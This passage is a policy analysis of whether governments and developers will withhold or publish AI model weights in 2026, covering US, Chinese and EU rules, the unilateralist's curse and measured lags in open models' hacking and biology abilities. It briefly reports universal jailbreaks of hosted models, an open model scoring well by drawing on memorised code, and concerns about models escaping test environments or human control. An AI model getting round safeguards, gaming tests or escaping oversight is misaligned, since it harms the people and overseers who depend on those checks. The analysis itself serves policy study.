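The government's decision not to restrict open weights probably mattered more than its encouragement. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines could plan releases in 2026 without asking permission. It is hard to estimate how many of those releases a stricter government would have stopped, since most of the models were behind the frontier and might have passed a safety test.

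### What would make withholding more or less likely

Mandatory testing before release would do the most to make developers withhold weights, as long as testers judged open-weight models without the filters that developers run on their own servers. Amodei has asked for mandatory tests, and Bessent's regulator could run them. The rule would matter to Meta and to any American start-up whose open model became good at hacking, but it would make little difference to Anthropic.

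Such a rule might be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should protect speech either way. If Alexander is right that a serious attack would lead to a panicked ban, developers could challenge it, but they might stop publishing weights while they waited for a ruling.

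Hedlin wants the government to encourage publication by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers that release frontier models meeting set standards of performance and safety. In the hypothetical example of the company with a large advertising business, publishing the expensive model left the company $600 million worse off than withholding it, so a larger government payment would make publishing the better choice. Anthropic would need far more, so the money would mainly attract companies that already had something to gain from publishing.

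Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to distil their models. This would improve open models. It might also make it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep withholding their weights, because they would earn a fee and the government could still get a strong American alternative to Kimi.

Another order like the one in June would increase demand for models that nobody can switch off. Closed developers would lose some business, but they could meet that demand by publishing a weaker model's weights, and other companies could also meet it.

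Tighter limits on chips could reduce the pressure on American companies to publish strong models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there. If the rule works, Chinese open models will probably improve more slowly, and an American company will be able to beat them with an open model that is further behind its own best model.

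## What China and Europe want from their open-weight developers

Neither China nor the European Union is known to have stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights. Both want open-weight models partly to depend less on American companies. But in October 2026 China proposed export controls that could let officials decide whether the weights of its strongest models go abroad, while the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to test and document such models. China is therefore more likely than the EU to stop a release, and its choice matters more because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

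### Why open release has suited Beijing

Chinese companies publish weights partly because they are short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that companies short of chips struggle to serve all their users while training the next model, and that publishing the weights lets other hosts serve some of those users. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can tune their products to a popular model directly. They need the help because, according to Liang, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

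Publishing weights also wins over foreign customers who distrust Chinese services. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company.

China's government gets influence and prestige from its open-weight developers. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries with AI. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept Chinese technical standards. His claim is speculative, because a team that has downloaded Qwen can retrain it and ignore China's rules. The prestige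 is easier to see. When Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, the state-run Global Times presented the case as proof of the value of China's open approach.

Chinese scholars also defend open weights as a matter of national independence. With the weights, a ministry, a bank or the army can train a model on secret data and run it offline, without the risk that a foreign company will cut off access. The Chinese state therefore has good reason to hold the weights of a Chinese model, but this is only a weak argument for publishing them, because the developer could give the state a private copy. The argument is stronger in countries like Singapore, which can download a strong model more easily than build one.

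Beijing has not made all Chinese companies release their model weights, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue.

### Xi's speech

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, China's president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Moonshot posted the model's weights ten days after the speech. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised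 Beijing still allowed it.

The speech clearly favoured openness but did not commit China to publishing frontier weights. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 policy document. State media have since used it for other kinds of sharing, including chip designs. ASPI concludes that the phrase is vague enough for Beijing to exclude frontier models later. Alibaba seems to have responded to the speech, announcing two days later that Qwen 3.8 would be open, although Qwen 3.7 had been closed. By the autumn it was again introducing a flagship model without weights.

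Chinese officials had already been discussing limits on overseas access to the country's top AI models. Earlier in July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, under the headline *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The sources did not know whether or when limits would take effect.

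### What China has published and what it has only proposed

The table separates rules from intentions, as they stood in mid-November 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September | Official guidance, not binding | Warns about open models' safeguards |
| Registration before export, from 16 October | In force | May oblige a developer to report a release |
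| Licences to export the most capable models | Official draft | Could require permission, though open-source exports may get it automatically |
| Ban on exporting AI with strong attack abilities | Official draft | Could forbid some releases |
| Secrecy for models that affect national security | Scholars' proposal | Would forbid some releases |

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework is even-handed about open and closed models. It warns that people can remove open models' safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules and users cannot adjust them. In a CCTV interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators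 can use the framework as a yardstick even though it is not law. The interviewer mentioned red lines for downloading and using open models, which would mainly restrict users rather than the company that publishes the models.

The export proposal is much more important for developers. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The weights of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

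- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, meets the first condition. The last condition could apply to much weaker models. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that officials might use any of several leaderboards, including OpenRouter's. Global Times reported in July that six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese, among them DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which is popular partly because it is cheap.

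Two exceptions in China's draft export curbs could leave most open releases unaffected. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get simplified treatment, such as automatic licences. But a new model is not in the public domain until someone publishes it, so a licence would matter at the first upload. The control would achieve very little if a developer could avoid it by posting the weights on a Chinese site first.

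It is unclear whether automatic licences would be a formality, because an official who has to issue a licence may also be able to delay it or ask for changes. Colville sees the main question about the draft as whether it would mean more paperwork or a new way to control open models. Concordia AI seems to expect the milder result, since it describes the rules as "not the end of open weight" in the title of its October briefing, listed in its *AI Safety in China*.

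The harshest part of the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Exporters could not apply for a licence, though technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop malicious groups from attacking critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to general models that are good at hacking or only to systems built for attack. Tencent and Moonshot both reduced their new models' hacking abilities that autumn, so they may have feared the broader reading.

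Companies must already register any export of the listed technologies. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that this includes licensing a model's weights for use abroad. It stresses that registration is not a permit, and that the draft's exceptions take effect only when the ministries publish a final list. ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), found no earlier case in which Beijing required registration while a list was still in draft, and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license.

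In the first test of the interim rule, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after registration began. It is not publicly known whether the company registered, but the rule did not stop the release of a model well above the proposed size limit. The release is weaker evidence about the final rules, since a company that expects to need a licence in January has a reason to publish in November. CNews (2026), citing a Reuters source, reports that the government could approve the controls before the end of the year.

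### Why Beijing might tighten its rules

At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers register basic open models with the state, submit frontier models to export controls and a security review, and in principle keep private any models that bear on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read strictly, the condition about computer systems would cover most good coding models.

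By late July, state media had presented a similar idea to the general public. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by CCTV, wrote in *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* that basic abilities could be open, some frontier abilities partly open, and high-risk ones subject to access controls. It said China's support for openness does not mean spreading every ability unconditionally. The state broadcaster was preparing readers for a policy the government had not adopted, so the article shows the direction of official thinking but not how far it would go.

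A machine-learning engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that Beijing can worry less about open weights because the best models are now so large that few people can run them at a scale that would threaten China. The one country that certainly can, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument applies less well to criminals than to a rival army, since criminals can rent machines or use a hosting service. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in a New York Times report summarised by 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) that China would never give the public unrestricted access to a model that really had dangerous abilities in hacking or biology.

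Sheehan is probably right about what Beijing would do once convinced of the danger, but it is less clear that Beijing would be convinced before the weights were public. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for very few Chinese models. If officials also see few results, they may learn what a model can do at about the same time as everyone else.

### The talks with the United States

China and the United States could also agree to limit releases of model weights, but their autumn talks produced no such agreement. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported in September that disputes over AI would feature prominently in talks that month. After Trump and Xi met, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios.

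An agreement to limit the publication of weights would be easier to check than most AI agreements, since anyone can see what a company has put on Hugging Face. The United States would give up little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold their best weights, but China would lose its companies' main route into foreign markets. Beijing would want something in return, most obviously looser chip controls. China's October draft suggests that Beijing would rather write its own limits, which it can loosen whenever that suits Chinese companies.

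### What the EU's AI Act asks

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not forbid publishing weights. Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and a description of the architecture, is exempt from the first two duties, on the reasoning that publication already gives outsiders much of that information.

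The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model is probably below this threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and a chip running at its full rated speed does about 10^15 operations a second, so the total was at most 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 are far larger and probably exceed the threshold.

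Open models above the threshold get no exemption because the exemption is based on transparency, and being able to inspect a dangerous model does not make it safe. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially valuable when the developer plans to release the model openly, because compliance is harder to ensure afterward.

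These duties require a developer to reduce the risk, but the Act sets no level of danger at which it must withhold a model's weights. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers took effect in August 2026. To stop an open release, the Commission would have to use them in the short time between notification and publication.

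A developer can also publish a model under a licence that excludes Europe. Meta's terms for Llama 4 denied a licence to people and companies based in the EU, although anyone could copy the files from the internet. This kind of exclusion prevents European businesses from legally using the model but does not stop criminals from using it.

### Mistral and European independence

Mistral is the EU's only developer near the frontier, which gives European governments a strong reason not to obstruct it. In late 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young European companies. The final law was weaker than some members of the European Parliament wanted, but it imposed binding rules instead of the voluntary codes the three governments had asked for.

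The wish for independence did not stop Mistral from launching its first Large model as a closed service and announcing a partnership with Microsoft, weeks after EU governments approved the AI Act in February 2024. Even with a closed model, a French ministry could still have a European supplier, just as a Chinese ministry could have a private copy of a closed Chinese model. But the wish for independence does bring Mistral customers who want to run a model on their own machines, out of reach of an American order like the one that shut down Fable 5. Publishing the weights of Large 4 lets them do so without negotiating with anyone, and it shows buyers outside France that they would not depend on Mistral either.

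The open-source exemption probably had little to do with Mistral's release of Large 4. The model is large enough to lose the exemption, and its licence restricts commercial hosting, so it does not count as free and open-source under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Mistral therefore has to meet the full duties whether or not it publishes the weights, and the law gives it no strong incentive either way.

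### How likely each government is to stop a release

There is perhaps a one in ten chance that Beijing will publicly order a leading company not to publish a particular model by the end of 2027. Such an order would embarrass a government that has just offered open AI to the developing world, and officials can get the same result privately. It is more likely than not that officials will quietly pressure a company into delaying, weakening or withholding a leading model over the same period. This may already have happened, given how Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot behaved after the October draft, but each may have had other reasons.

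The chance that the European Commission will stop a release by then is probably below one in twenty. It has the legal power to stop one but has never done so, the strongest open models come from companies outside the EU, and EU governments want Mistral to succeed.

The best evidence of quiet pressure in China would be a company that sells access to a model, misses its announced date for the weights and never publishes them, especially if two or three companies did so after the final export list appeared. Other signs would be weights available only to registered users in China, or a weaker version for foreigners. Several models with just under 2 trillion weights would suggest that companies were avoiding the licence because they did not expect it to be automatic. If Moonshot or DeepSeek instead published a model above the limits soon after the list took effect, with its hacking abilities intact,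 the controls would look like a formality.

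## Whether one open release defeats withholding by everyone else

Withholding weights probably can't stop a dangerous ability from becoming public eventually, but the delay can be worthwhile. A government can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but a single capable developer anywhere can give a model to everyone. Some people conclude that withholding is pointless because the least cautious developer determines what becomes public. In 2026, the best open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match closed models' hacking abilities, so the value of withholding depends on what people do with those months.

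### The unilateralist's curse

The argument that one open releaser defeats withholding by everyone else has three premises. Several developers can build a model with a given ability. Any of them can publish the weights without asking the others. Once one of them does, anyone can copy the model and nobody can recall it. The ability therefore stays unavailable to the public only if every developer that can build such a model withholds the weights.

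*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one member of a group can act alone and affect everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one importer was enough for rabbits to spread across the country.

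Suppose there are n developers, and each has a probability p of publishing, independently of the others. All of them withhold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing their weights, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If each has only a 2% chance, that falls to 18%. The chance also grows over time, because developers decide again with every new model. At 2% per developer per year, the chance of at least one release within five years is 64%.

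Bostrom and colleagues explain how a harmful release could happen even if every developer meant well. In their model, a release has a true value to society, which may be negative. Each developer sees only an estimate, the true value plus a random error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the release happens, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will wrongly publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and about 82% with ten.

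Bidders at an auction face a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder therefore bids lower, and a developer can make a similar adjustment by asking what it would believe if all its rivals had decided to withhold. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when true values and errors follow the same bell curve, four developers should each publish only if they estimate the model's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. The chance that at least one of them publishes a model whose true value is −1 then falls from about 50% to 9%, while a model whose true value is +1 is still published 94% of the time.

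This correction helps with honest mistakes, but it does less to restrain a company that gains from a release regardless of the effect on everyone else. Moonshot, for example, attracts customers and gets attention from investors by publishing its weights.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that people who acted without general consent have usually done more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Two Brown University researchers published a copy of GPT-2 in 2019, and the misuse that OpenAI feared did not appear, which supports the reply's argument. The record is less reassuring about models that can do much more damage, because one bad release could outweigh many harmless ones.

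### When developers' decisions are linked

The figure of 65% assumes that the ten developers decide independently, which real developers do not.

The developers may share evidence. Suppose an outside institute tests the model, and its results are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Each developer has a 1% chance of publishing the weights after alarming results and a 19% chance after reassuring ones. Each developer's average chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one release falls to 49%, and nearly all the releases follow reassuring results. However, if the test misses a danger, it misleads all ten developers at once.

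A common rule makes every developer that follows it less likely to release its weights, but one developer outside it can undo most of the benefit. If nine developers accept a rule that cuts each one's chance of release to 1%, and a tenth stays outside with a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten releases its weights is 54%. This is the main weakness of a purely American rule, and the reason Amodei wants safety testing to be global.

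Developers also copy one another. If nine of them did whatever the first one did, the chance of a release would be 10% again. Copying is more worrying after a release, when other companies can say that their own model adds little risk. The public already has the ability by then, but further releases give people more versions to choose from, including smaller ones that run on cheaper machines.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that all developers are alike. Moonshot, Z.ai and four others routinely publish their best models, so most abilities they have reached are almost certain to be released unless a government intervenes or a company changes its policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are often the only companies with the newest abilities. If each had a 2% chance of publishing, the chance of a release would be about 6%. That chance rises steeply when a company that usually publishes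 catches up, so the important question is how long that takes.

### How late the open release comes

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. They compared models on an index that combines many tests, and recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results to allow for uncertainty. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

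That is a generous standard. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, ahead of GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Epoch AI adds that its figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

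The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, which used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

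The second kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall when it plans badly over a long job, even if it has the hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

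Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models were catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a longer estimate in October 2026, putting Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The two groups use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap grew again.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 reached GPT-5.4's level on the Intelligence Index after only 3.4 months.

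| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

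Biology has had much less attention. The Next Web describes a study by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends. A determined attacker could have removed any refusals anyway, but their absence also helps people who would not know how to alter the model.

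All these figures are averages or single cases, and the lag has varied a good deal. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that it took more than a year for an open model, the largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4, but that DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months.

The lag is also longer for people who want to run a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

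The other open model AISI tested, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 in June, and no untested open model was better than DeepSeek's, the lag that month would have been nearly seven months instead of four. So Z.ai shortened the lag by two or three months, but Anthropic's decision to withhold Opus 4.6 still delayed public access to weights that capable by four months.

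### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026, is a good test of whether open models still trail by the usual four to seven months after a large advance. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict how quickly open models would repeat those jumps. If the usual lag held, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

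AISI found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, and a closed rival took only weeks to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

By June, some people thought an open model had nearly caught up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had matched leading American models in tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* shows that such results depend heavily on the software around the model. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, while Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's own tool. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive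 Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that the model often completed the early stages of Irregular's long attack scenarios but could not finish any of them.

Kimi K3 completed one network attack in the July tests, apparently on the same network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. An open-weight model had thus caught up in under four months by the loosest standard, completing such an attack at least once. On average, though, K3 didn't get nearly as far as the best American models. The Decoder reports that it also trailed them by a wide margin on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code.

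Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress from closed models with GPT-5.2, which was eight months older. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so scores on such tests may overstate its skill with unfamiliar software.

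The closest match to something Mythos Preview had done came in October, from GLM-5.3. When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who have not installed the fix. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes without human help. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Epoch counted releases and Anthropic counted fixes, so the results are not directly comparable. Anthropic's public models could also build some of these exploits with their safeguards off, so the ability was never unique to Mythos Preview.

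In November the testing company Vals reported an even smaller gap. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated company networks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. The models were following multi-step instructions, which is probably easier than planning an attack. Vals did not compare DeepSeek's model with Mythos Preview.

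No known test up to early December shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview's overall hacking ability. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3, released in August, is level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. An open model could have caught up without published evidence, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November. Still, withholding Mythos Preview seems to have delayed open access to comparable hacking ability by at least six months on the hardest tasks, and by much less on some easier ones.

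### What people can do during the lag

#### Finding and fixing flaws

The clearest use of the lag is to repair software before attackers get equally good tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*.

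Finding a flaw helps only once someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and the companies responsible can deal with 2,000 a month. They would finish in five months, which is soon enough if an open model arrives after seven months. If it arrives after four, 2,000 flaws would remain. A few extra months can therefore make a large difference if companies use them.

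The lag helps less with flaws that people discover later. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced its first working demonstration of an attack on a Windows flaw within 31 minutes, and that its slowest full exploit took about 5.7 hours. Companies often need much longer to install a fix, because they have to check that it won't crash their systems and may have to switch those systems off for a while. Once an open model can do the same work, attackers will be able to exploit a flaw after its fix is published but before slow companies have installed it. During the lag, companies need to learn to install fixes faster as well as clear the existing backlog.

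#### Preparing biological defences

A delay of a few months is less useful against biological weapons. In that time a government could tighten the screening of DNA orders or buy more protective equipment, but it could not develop a new vaccine and build the factories to make it.

OpenAI began treating a closed model as High for biological risk in July 2025, so governments have had more than a year's warning that open models might reach that level. If SaferAI is right that open models are only a few months behind in biology, a government that waits for the next closed model to cause alarm will act too late.

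#### Learning from monitored use

A developer that monitors its hosted model can learn which attacks are common, which safeguards fail, and whether the model helps criminals as much as tests suggested. It can share these findings with the police and companies at risk, and other developers can use them when deciding whether to publish a similar model.

Scott Alexander thinks the lag also limits the danger that open models with harmful aims will escape human control. If the leading closed models are trustworthy, he writes, they will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. He admits that nobody yet knows how to make those models trustworthy.

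The lag can mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times as long. Defenders with access to the closed models have that advantage, but those without access, such as a small hospital, have to rely on others to find and fix security flaws.

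### When the lag is worth little

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the model's abilities immediately and without the developer's safeguards. If the thief is a government, it will probably keep the model to itself, so most criminals will still have to wait for an open release. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone can get the model without waiting, as happened when the first Llama model leaked in 2023.

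The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks. If three closed developers each had a 3% chance of a public leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 9%. The real probabilities are unknown. A company that withholds its weights but guards them badly can't count on the full lag before open models catch up.

Rivals can also catch up cheaply without stealing anything. One way is distillation. Axios reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2, though nobody has proved it. Another way is to train an existing open model further. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later training that improves a model's behaviour and skills. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2, so another group with enough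 money, data and skill could have attempted the same improvement without waiting for GLM-5.3's weights.

Z.ai's self-imposed delay was probably less useful than it seemed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to warn the makers of a few important programs, but much too short for most users to install the fixes.

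Open models' lag behind closed ones also gives little protection against a harm that requires only a fixed level of ability. In hacking, an attacker's success depends partly on the defender's tools, so a defender with a better model keeps some advantage even after the attacker gets a good one. Making a known poison, by contrast, takes a fixed amount of knowledge. Once an open model can supply it, more capable closed models don't hinder the poisoner unless somebody has used them to build a better defence.

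Open models can already provide some biological knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that open models could do much the same by August 2025. If answering written questions were enough to make a weapon, withholding a newer model would no longer help. But those open models still trailed experts at fixing laboratory procedures, and a closed model's lead could still matter for that harder skill.

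### What safeguards on hosted models protect

Until open models catch up, the safeguards on a closed model restrict access to abilities that no open model has. If Anthropic refuses to help someone attack a hospital, that person has no equally good open model to turn to. Strict measures, such as the limits OpenAI and Anthropic place on who may use their best hacking models, are easiest to justify for these newest abilities.

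Withholding the weights achieves much less if these safeguards are weak, because an attacker who can get past them doesn't need to wait for an open model. The universal jailbreaks that Far.ai found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore a bigger problem before an open model catches up than afterwards. During that period, the developer should look hardest for ways around its filters and for customers who open many accounts to avoid a ban.

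A hosted model's safeguards prevent less harm once an equally capable open model appears, but they still prevent some. Suppose 100 people ask the hosted model for help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 95. If no open model is as capable, only five get help. If one is, and 60 of the 95 switch to it, 65 get help. The other 35 may not know about the open model, or may give up after the first refusal. The developer also still learns from the people who try its own service.

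Price will deter few attackers from using open models. In Vals' tests, an attack with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46, compared with $2 to $3 for DeepSeek's model. The Geek reports that Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks limits on access to closed models may work less well than their developers expected. He also thinks low prices give defenders a strong reason to use open models.

Safeguards also hinder honest users, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July break-in, and they hinder them no less once an open model catches up. When GLM-5.3 can do a hacking task as well as a closed model, the closed model's refusal mainly stops beginners and inconveniences security staff. A developer could reasonably loosen its filters for such tasks while still monitoring accounts, and keep its strictest controls for tasks that only its newest model can do.

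This would be a poor rule for biology. A mistaken refusal affects a fairly small number of researchers, whom the developer can vet, while one beginner who succeeds could kill many people. Even if a capable open model is available, a closed developer has good reason to keep refusing those requests.
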